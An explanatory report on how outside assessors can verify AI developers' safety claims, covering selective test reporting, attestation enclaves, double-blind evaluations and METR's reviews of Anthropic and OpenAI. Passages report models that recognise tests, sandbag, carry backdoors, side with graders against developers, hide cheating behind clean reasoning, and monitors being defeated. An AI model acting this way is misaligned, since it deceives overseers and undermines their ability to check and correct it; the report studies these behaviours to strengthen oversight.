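Alder's protocol allows only one run, because repetition gives a filter at the limit more chances to pass by luck. If each of *n* independent tests has a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 40% for ten tests, 51% for 14 and 75% for 27.

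Alder's engineers needn't intend to cheat. After each failure they might adjust the filter and test it again with new requests. Even if none of the adjustments has any effect, the filter has a good chance of eventually passing, and the engineers will probably believe the last adjustment worked.

A certifier who knows about all the runs can correct for them. If Alder wanted ten runs, the certifier could lower the protocol's maximum from 20 requests in 3,000 to 16, which would keep the overall chance of a false pass at about 4%. She can't do this if Alder mentions only one run. OpenAI asks for outside evaluation reports to include how many attempts the model had at the tasks, but its list of details has no item for earlier, unreported evaluations.

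The formula assumes independent tests. If Alder sends the same requests to the same filter every time, the results will be similar, and Alder will gain less from repeating the test. Alder can also choose its evidence after seeing the results of a single run, for example by dividing 3,000 requests into twenty topics and publishing the five with the best results.

### Llama 4, Volkswagen and Cruise

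Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study quoted in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025, and that the public saw only the best variant's score.

Some of this was legitimate, because the variants were different models and a company may reasonably want to find the best one. But the top score in a large group is usually partly due to luck. If all 27 variants had been equally good, the highest score would still have been about two standard errors above their true level. Readers who didn't know about the other 26 couldn't allow for that.

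The Llama 4 variant that reached second place also differed from the one Meta released to the public. It was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the released version came 32nd when the leaderboard added it. Outsiders exposed both problems by testing the public model and by working out from the leaderboard's data which anonymous models belonged to which company.

Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls up during a test and down on the road. The laboratory readings were accurate, but they did not show how much the cars polluted in normal driving.

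Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered evidence of the deception by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable testing equipment on board. In results published in 2014, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and still found high emissions. In August 2015 an employee told the regulator about the cheating software, against his supervisors' instructions. The company formally admitted using it in September, when regulators were refusing to approve its models for the next year. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

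An assessor can use the West Virginia researchers' method on AI models that recognise a test, by measuring how they behave in ordinary use.

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, misled its regulators by leaving out part of what happened in a crash. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written reports to the national road safety regulator described the collision but omitted the dragging.

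Lawyers hired by Cruise later found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the day after the incident. Cruise had a video of the whole incident and tried to play it at the meetings, but its staff had connection problems and didn't point out the dragging. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the national regulator $1.5 million. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had submitted a false report.

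In all three cases, people found the problem through evidence the company hadn't selected: data from a leaderboard, measurements on a road, or another agency's knowledge of a video. A certifier with only the company's file would probably have missed it.

### Tests that the assessor writes and runs

An outside assessor can check Alder most directly by writing her own harmful requests and sending them to Heron. Alder then no longer chooses the prompts, the number of runs or the scoring. But it still supplies the model, and she can't tell from Heron's answers alone whether this is the version customers will get.

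Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they don't have time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as adequate for most model evaluations. During a longer evaluation, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the released version may differ from the tested one.

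Her prompts also become less useful as soon as she uses them. If she sends them through Alder's ordinary interface, Alder receives them in plain text and might train the next version on them, perhaps by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that benchmark data had leaked into the training of roughly half of 31 models.

Organisations that run benchmarks therefore keep some questions secret. AILuminate, a safety benchmark developed by MLCommons, has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test in each language, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* A model that does much better on the public prompts than on the private ones has probably learned the public ones. Using a secret test set doesn't show whether its questions are poor, though, and secrecy makes it harder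 for other experts to check.

### Registered tests and hashed logs

Registering a test in advance, as NAAIMES recommends, makes it hard for Alder to change the pass mark or the scoring afterwards, but does little about tests that Alder never registers. Alder could try the filter privately until it was confident of a pass, then register the test and run it again for the record. The assessor can make this private testing much less useful by supplying new requests after Alder registers.

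A hashed log makes it harder to remove a bad result later. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint. Changing a single digit in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and finding a different file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each entry in a hashed log contains the fingerprint of the one before, so changing or removing an earlier entry also changes the latest fingerprint.

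Suppose Alder records every filter test in such a log and sends the latest fingerprint to the assessor each evening. On Tuesday, 30 of 1,000 requests get through the filter. On Friday, Alder deletes that entry. The deletion changes every later fingerprint, so the log no longer matches the fingerprint Alder sent on Tuesday. The assessor can detect this when she asks for the log, even though she has seen only meaningless strings until then.

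But Alder can leave Tuesday's test out of the log altogether, or enter 3 instead of 30 that day. The hash would then show only that the false entry hadn't been changed since. A log is much more useful if the testing software writes it automatically and staff can't run tests in any other way. The assessor could also compare the log with records of computer use, although 1,000 short requests take so little computing that an unlogged run would be hard to spot.

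### Access to the model's internals and to training records

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access for outside evaluators. The levels differ in how deeply an evaluator can examine the model and how much she learns about the developer's own tests.

| Level | What an assessor could do with Heron | What Alder would tell her about its own tests | When the level might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
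| AL1, black-box | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Assurances about the results, including any that conflict | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2, grey-box | Also see the probabilities of possible words, fine-tune the model and see how filters respond | Methods, frequency, sample sizes and confidence intervals | Significant jumps in capability |
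| AL3, white-box | Also examine and change the model's internal states, and test the filters separately | Full reports, including transcripts of attempts to break the model | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the evaluation |

Charnock and colleagues think these levels correspond to three standards in the EU Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. The Code doesn't specify which kinds of access each standard requires.

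Whether the assessor hears about Alder's failed filter test could depend on the level. At AL1 she relies on Alder's assurance that it has no conflicting results, similar to the one OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. Alder might say this in good conscience because it retrained the filter after the failure. At AL2 she should learn that Alder ran the test twice, and at AL3 she could read about the 30 requests that got through. All of this assumes that Alder hands over everything the level requires.

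Deeper access to the model also makes some measurements more precise. A language model gives each possible next word a probability. An assessor who can see these probabilities may find that Heron has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a harmful answer with a particular phrase. Confirming this by sampling would take tens of thousands of attempts. She would still have to consider other ways a harmful answer could begin.

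AL1 is particularly weak against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a specific trigger. An assessor who never types the trigger won't see the behaviour. Looking inside the model improves her chances but doesn't guarantee success. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team couldn't reliably tell which ones, even with access to the models' internals. Tests based only on the models' answers failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated a weaker model. Methods that read the models' internal states did better, though they also had weaknesses.

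Training records can reveal things that the finished model doesn't. An assessor with access to the training data can search it for her own test questions. Apollo Research also wants outsiders to examine versions saved during training, because a model may start to scheme partway through and learn to hide it before release. MINT Research describes an Apollo experiment on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an earlier version sided with its grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a later version did so 87% of the time.

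Apollo also wants assessors to review how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose Alder sees Heron reasoning about how to cheat, and each time trains it on examples with nicer reasoning. Each correction might be sensible, but after enough of them Heron may have learned to keep its reasoning clean without becoming more honest, and only the history would show this. The history can also mislead if staff didn't recognise the warning signs or didn't write them down.

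### Interviews and whistleblowers

Interviews can uncover tests that are missing from the file. The assessor might ask each engineer separately how many times the team ran the filter test, who decided to use the English requests, and whether anyone objected. If one engineer says two runs and another says ten, she can look for the missing runs. More than 100 people at Cruise knew about the dragging, so a few direct questions could have revealed it within a day.

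But she has to know what to ask, and Alder may choose whom she meets or send a lawyer to sit in. Employees can also be sincerely wrong. An engineer who mistakenly believes that the tenth adjustment fixed the filter will say so with confidence.

Whistleblowers can reveal problems that the assessor didn't ask about. But somebody has to know about the problem, realise it matters and accept the risk to their career, even where the law protects them. In the Volkswagen case, the employee spoke up more than a year after outside researchers had published their measurements, by which time regulators were already pressing for an explanation. Whistleblowing is also unlikely to reveal a mistake that nobody inside the company has noticed, such as test requests that look nothing like real attacks.

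### How hardware attestation works

Trust in people's accounts becomes less important if the computer itself can prove what it ran. Hardware attestation does this with a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties can use one. For Alder and an outside assessor, it would work like this:

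1. The manufacturer builds unique secret numbers into a chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. As the enclave starts up, it takes a hash of each layer of software before running it.
3. The assessor sends a random number. The enclave returns a signed report with the hashes, her random number and a new public key for the session. The random number proves that the report is fresh, so Alder can't reuse one from an earlier day.
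4. She compares the hashes with the ones she expects. To find those, she or somebody she trusts builds the same software from its public source code.
5. If everything matches, she encrypts her prompts so that only this enclave can read them. Alder sends Heron's weights into the enclave in the same way.
6. Once both sides have approved the code, the enclave runs it, sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should get them, and shuts down.

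Alder never sees the prompts, the assessor never sees the weights, and neither can secretly substitute a different program.

The last step is difficult because both sides may want to keep some of their code secret too. Alder doesn't want to reveal how it runs Heron efficiently, and the assessor doesn't want to reveal how she marks the answers. But if she can't read Alder's code, she can't be sure it won't copy her prompts and send them out. Trask and colleagues solve this by letting each side black out parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The assessor then knows that the hidden code can't leak her prompts, even though she can't read it.

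The method still requires some trust. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer for the lowest layers of software, which are secret. If the secret numbers leaked, somebody could forge a report. The manufacturer and the company that runs the machine could also defeat the protection by working together.

### How zero-knowledge proofs work

A zero-knowledge proof does a similar job with mathematics instead of special hardware. It convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Alder could use one to prove that Heron gave certain answers without showing anyone the weights:

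1. Alder publishes a cryptographic commitment to Heron's weights. Like a sealed envelope, it hides the contents and prevents Alder from swapping them later.
2. The assessor sends her prompts, and Alder runs Heron on them.
3. Alder writes the whole calculation as a huge set of equations, each linking one small step to the next. All the equations hold only if Alder did every step correctly with the weights in the envelope.
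4. Alder turns the equations into a short proof, with random numbers mixed in so that the proof reveals nothing about the weights.
5. The assessor checks the proof, which takes far less work than repeating the calculation.

Many of these systems use polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1, to catch one wrong step among billions with a quick check. Alder encodes its calculation so that any error changes the polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million values of *x*. If the check uses a value picked at random from 10³⁸ possibilities, a false calculation has at most a 1 in 10³² chance of passing.

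Alder could also prove the final score by including the marking program in the proof. But in this arrangement Alder has to see the prompts to run Heron on them, so the proof keeps the weights secret but not the test. Producing such a proof also takes far more computing than running the model. Charnock and colleagues think tools like enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs need to handle large calculations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale.

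### AVERI's double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, reported that it had run a test of this kind on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap commercial model released the year before. The prompts came from AILuminate's reserve set, which no model had processed before. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

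The test ran in an enclave on Google's own cloud, using a single Nvidia H100 processor and PySyft, software from the nonprofit OpenMined. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. It took no payment for the work.

| | Google | AVERI | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's weights | Yes | No | No |
| Test prompts | No | Yes | No |
| Gemini's answers | No | Yes | No |
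| Google's code for running Gemini | Yes | Not all of it | No |
| AVERI's findings | In a confidential report | Yes | No |
| The method | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Gemini test was an advance on a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute because both sides had confidential material to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that neither side had anything confidential to protect in the earlier trial, which used only public material because it was meant to test the technology. Singapore's AI Safety Institute did a second evaluation of the same Gemini model, using its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore.

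The pilot fell short of the full design in three ways, all of which Trask and colleagues disclose. First, Google couldn't run Gemini on open-source components alone without extensive engineering, so some proprietary code remained, and AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or limit it to approved functions. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Second, outsiders can't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hashes, because each build uses private signing keys. Third, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

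Google therefore owned the model, hosted the machine and helped verify that the machine was behaving properly. That isn't evidence that Google looked at the prompts, and it would have had little to gain from cheating in a pilot whose scores nobody planned to publish. But AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, and the technology is supposed to make that trust unnecessary. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state without qualification in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts, but the technical report supports a more qualified claim. Half of the report's thirty authors have Google affiliations, so they deserve credit for describing the gaps so plainly.

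AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures but published no score, so the public learned nothing about how safe Gemini is. This was reasonable for a test of the method. In a real certification, however, a developer that could keep bad results confidential could commission several double-blind tests and announce only the one it passed. The enclave stops Alder from seeing the questions, but the two sides would need a separate agreement to publish the result whatever it was.

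The technology may not be the main obstacle to wider use. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review are now the bottleneck, and that the technology adds less than 5% to the computing needed, based on Nvidia's measurements. Larger models would need many connected processors, which the pilot didn't attempt.

### What a proven test still leaves open

Even a flawless attestation shows only that a particular program ran on particular inputs. If the assessor's 3,000 requests were rephrasings of the same 40, the enclave would reliably confirm that Heron had passed, but the test would have covered only 40 distinct requests. The enclave also would not stop Heron from recognising the prompts as a test and behaving differently.

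The tested model may also differ from the one that customers use. The Gemini pilot examined a copy that Google had loaded into the enclave, and Trask and colleagues don't describe comparing it with the copies that serve the public. A developer can also change a system's behaviour without changing the weights, by rewriting its standing instructions or relaxing a filter. Alder could publish a hash of Heron's weights on the day of the test, but customers can't see which file its servers load.

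Alder could prove the link by running the public version of Heron in enclaves too, so that a customer's software could check the attestation before sending a question. That would be a large undertaking for a model that needs many processors. Each update would also change the hashes, so the assessor would have to test the new version or at least approve the change.

A cheaper method is to repeat the test after launch from ordinary customer accounts. Suppose 15 of 3,000 requests got through in the certified test and 45 of 3,000 similar ones get through in the public version. The difference is much too large to be chance, so either Alder must have changed something or Heron must behave differently outside tests. The assessor can't tell which from the numbers alone, but she has good grounds to suspend the certificate and ask Alder for an explanation. She should use new requests and accounts that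 Alder can't trace to her, because Alder could treat her better than its other customers if it recognised her.

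## What outside reviewers examine, and on what terms

An assessor who repeats the filter test after launch can find out whether Heron still meets the 1 in 100 limit. She can't learn from the test whether Alder's executives knew about the failed first run when they approved the release, or whether staff followed the rest of the framework. For that she needs Alder's records and people who will talk to her, and Alder controls access to both.

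### A compliance review, step by step

A compliance review checks whether a developer did what its own framework requires. Its value depends on what the developer and the reviewer settle before she starts. Here are a minimal and a more ambitious version for Alder:

| Step | Minimal review | More ambitious review |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The filter clause, once a year | Every clause, once a year and before each major release |
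| Standard | The framework as Alder interprets it | A list of checkable requirements that the reviewer draws up from the framework |
| Evidence | Documents that Alder selects | Test logs, minutes of the release meeting and private interviews |
| Judgement | Complied or didn't | A finding for each clause, including "not enough evidence to tell" |
| Report | A private letter to the executives | A full report to the board and a public summary that marks any redactions |
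| Follow-up | Alder decides what to do | Alder answers each finding by a deadline, and the reviewer checks the repairs |

If Alder agrees to the more ambitious version, the reviewer uses the filter clause to ask whether staff tested Heron before release, whether Heron crossed 60%, whether the filter met its limit, and whether the people who approved the release had seen the results.

The logs show that Heron scored 41% and then 63%, and that Alder correctly treated 63% as the result. The filter is harder to judge because the clause doesn't specify whether it limits the measured failure rate or the true one. The filter's 8 failures in 1,000 comply with a limit on the measured rate, but they don't prove compliance with a limit on the true rate. The reviewer should report both readings, because choosing one would mean deciding for Alder what its rule is.

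Then an engineer tells her that the summary for the executives left out the first run, in which 30 requests got through. No clause required Alder to include that run, so Alder hasn't broken its framework, but the board can now fix this gap in the framework. In the minimal version, she would probably have seen only the 63% and the 8 in 1,000, and reported full compliance.

Such reviews expose Alder's secrets to more people and take up staff time. A company that admits a small breach may also look worse than a rival that never let reviewers in. Alder can limit the damage by blacking out sensitive details and fixing problems before the reviewer publishes.

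The date of the review matters too. If a developer releases a model in June and a reviewer first examines it in December, the reviewer can report a breach, but customers will already have used the model for six months.

### What a finding is worth at each assurance level

Two reviewers can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. The access levels of Charnock and colleagues instead describe what an assessor may see. The last column of the table below applies each AAL to a favourable finding about Heron's filter.

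| Level | How the auditor works | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and speaks mainly about one system | The tests that Alder disclosed support its claim, provided that Alder described them accurately |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | Alder's claim also fits its internal records, so an honest mistake or a carelessly omitted test is less likely |
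| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted and covers the full range of systems, processes and risks | Alder could have misled the auditor only with considerable effort |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out materially significant deception | Alder didn't hide a failed test that would change the conclusion |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments, so they know the practical limits but also have an interest in developers commissioning more audits.

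A low level weakens favorable findings much more than unfavorable ones. An auditor who has seen only documents Alder chose may report that the filter works because Alder left out the failures. Readers can give more weight to the same auditor's finding that the filter doesn't work, since Alder had no reason to choose documents that made it look worse than it was.

Findings also go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues want each one to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. For example, a finding about Heron's filter might hold only for the tested version and lapse when Alder retrains it. They also recommend letting the company correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions. Factual corrections and conclusions can be hard to keep separate when the dispute is over how to interpret a number.

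### METR's review of Anthropic's February report

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered the risk that Anthropic's models would take harmful actions of their own accord. According to the report, Anthropic published it with an internal review and METR's outside review as practice for possible future obligations. METR noted that the public version already contained much of the evidence Anthropic cited, including test results, the behaviour of deployed models and information about safeguards. In March 2026, METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, this time with an unredacted copy (METR, 2026).

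The review METR (2026) published in May is the best example of what this kind of work can achieve. Anthropic had argued in its February risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR received non-public material and also drew on what it had learned from an earlier review. It mostly examined Anthropic's reasoning, especially its use of a survey on how staff worked with the model.

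METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and raised several objections:

- The survey had too few respondents and too few answer options, and the way Anthropic framed the questions made the answers hard to interpret. METR's own research had shown how poorly people judge such things.
- Anthropic had counted one missing response to a question as a negative response.
- Its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely, which could also be dangerous.

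The sample size matters more than the miscounted response, as an invented example shows. Suppose Alder asks 16 engineers whether Heron could replace a colleague. Fifteen say no and one leaves the question blank, but Alder reports 16 noes. Even if all 16 had said no, the 95% upper bound on the share of all engineers who would say yes would be about 17%. With only 15 noes, the bound is about 18%, so the mistake barely changes it. If the silent engineer thought Heron could replace a colleague, the bound rises to about 26%, and that engineer might be the one who has used the model most.

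METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. If it had relied only on the report, it would probably have disagreed. But by May, METR also had results from its own evaluations, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. The absence of such reports is useful evidence, but a reviewer working before launch couldn't have had it.

Anthropic responded by revising the report. METR then published an updated review beside the original but recommended that readers use the original, which shows what METR thought of the evidence before Anthropic improved it. METR also recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and other evidence that would give earlier warning of progress. The review led Anthropic to change its documents, but not its conclusion or the availability of Opus 4.6.

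### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

METR's next major review concerned a numerical threshold set by Anthropic, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but estimated that it was less than twofold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. This was consistent with Anthropic's public statement, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

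METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

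METR spent about 11 weeks measuring the pace of research at Anthropic, then released its results. Its evidence included benchmark scores of unreleased models, data on training compute, internal staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to METR's summary, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

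METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised it. An index of benchmark scores gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Because that interval includes 2, Anthropic would have to act under a rule that requires action unless the speedup is shown to be below 2, but not under a rule that requires action only if it is shown to be above 2.

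The verdict also depends on what counts as acceleration by AI. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own models. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. Anthropic could therefore be above the threshold if the whole speed-up counts, but below it if only the part attributed to AI does.

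For this assessment, METR had far more evidence than in May, but it still depended on Anthropic. Two Anthropic researchers collected data for METR, did analysis and gave feedback. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic occasionally withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive. METR's access seems closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, but the project covered one kind of risk rather than the whole company, and METR couldn't have ruled out deliberate deception.

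Some of the evidence shows why METR had been wary of surveys. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These estimates are of individual output rather than the company's overall progress, so they may not contradict a factor of 2. But a reviewer who had only the staff's estimates could easily have arrived at a much higher figure.

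### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's public report. METR could disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report was roughly 100 pages long, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

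Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR. The danger of speeding up other developers is a serious argument for the redactions.

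But the redactions also distort the debate, because critics can examine only the evidence that remains. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off improvement. Allowing for that, he thought the benchmark scores showed progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic had redacted, not on the scores. Ord's reading of the scores and METR's conclusion about the pace may both be right, but outsiders can't settle the disagreement without seeing the redacted evidence.

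Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to a regulator, and a redacted version to the public. The public would still have to trust somebody, but METR and the company under review would no longer be the only ones with the complete evidence. thezvi wants Congress to obtain METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary.

### The embedded teams

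On 15 October Anthropic announced an arrangement intended to last beyond a single report. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

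Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. As written, these terms are better for readers than those of the November assessment, when Anthropic could redact anything non-public. Much of what Anthropic removed then might not fit the new categories, depending on how broadly it interprets "model architecture".

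METR is the only assessor in the highest of three tiers, and it can publish without Anthropic's approval. Assessors in the middle tier can too, but they get less access. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, even though it is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, one of the gravest risks in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

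A month later, on 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Its earlier outside testers had received early versions of models, some with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the models' written reasoning, according to OpenAI. The new assessors will also see some training data, monitoring records or internal evaluations. thezvi quotes the terms at length:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
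- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two sides have also provisionally agreed on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. It hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access that would include information on how the results affect release decisions.
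- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

The table compares the announced terms. A dash means that these accounts leave the matter open.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
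|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about covert subversion | One large training run | Alignment evaluations | Model internals during training |
| Duration | — | Four months | — | Six weeks | — |
| Access | Close to that of internal risk staff | Selected models, records and staff | Versions of the model, its recorded behaviour and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, evaluations and staff | "Deep access", with few details |
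| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports | — | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI | Findings as the work progresses |
| Redaction | Listed categories, which METR can dispute | Confidential material, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | — | — | — |
| Power over release | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |

Suppose Apollo's rule on conversations with staff applied at Alder, and an engineer told the assessor that the team had run the filter test ten times, not twice. She could publish this only if Alder formally attested that it was true or she established it independently, perhaps from the test logs. If Alder refused to attest, she could report the refusal and explain how it limited her conclusions.

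The rule is sensible because employees can be wrong, and a casual remark shouldn't become a published finding. It also protects the engineer from becoming the sole source of an accusation. But Alder may not want to confirm the information most likely to embarrass it, and readers would then learn only that it had declined to attest to something.

### Narrow scopes and chosen colleagues

Much of the criticism of OpenAI's scheme is based on a promise its chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". Three former OpenAI safety researchers, all closely involved with METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, regard the November terms as a retreat from that promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

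OpenAI presents the scheme as part of its commitments under the White House accord, which required only independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi thinks it may well have met that requirement, but not Altman's standard.

The practical objections are about who decides what the assessors see. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. In many cases it also approves each member of the assessment team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

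If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. That could deter employees with something awkward to say. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, thinks conversations with staff help reviewers find their blind spots. She also points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

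OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and they have a procedure for getting a company statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's assurance work, says the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

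Developers also have reason to worry about the security of the confidential information they share with reviewers. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents, according to its *Updates*. Attackers stole an access key for public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but a small nonprofit that holds secrets from several competing developers is an attractive target.

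A review with a narrow scope can still be useful, because a few skilled people may need only a few weeks to find that a particular defence doesn't work. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring after three weeks of trying to defeat it. A METR employee had done much the same at Anthropic in March.

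A narrow review is much less informative when it finds nothing. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledges that the agreed scope is "less expansive". If METR finds no serious misbehaviour in one training run, that is little evidence about the others.

None of the four projects directly checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework, as thezvi notes. Transluce's proposed second visit would come closest, because it would cover how test results influence releases. To judge whether OpenAI's decisions on GPT-6 Astra complied with the Preparedness Framework, outsiders will still have to rely on OpenAI's public posts.

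### Too few people

Anthropic compares its outside reviewers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that the banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure behind them. He still prefers six reviewers to none, and suggests adding more as the models become more capable.

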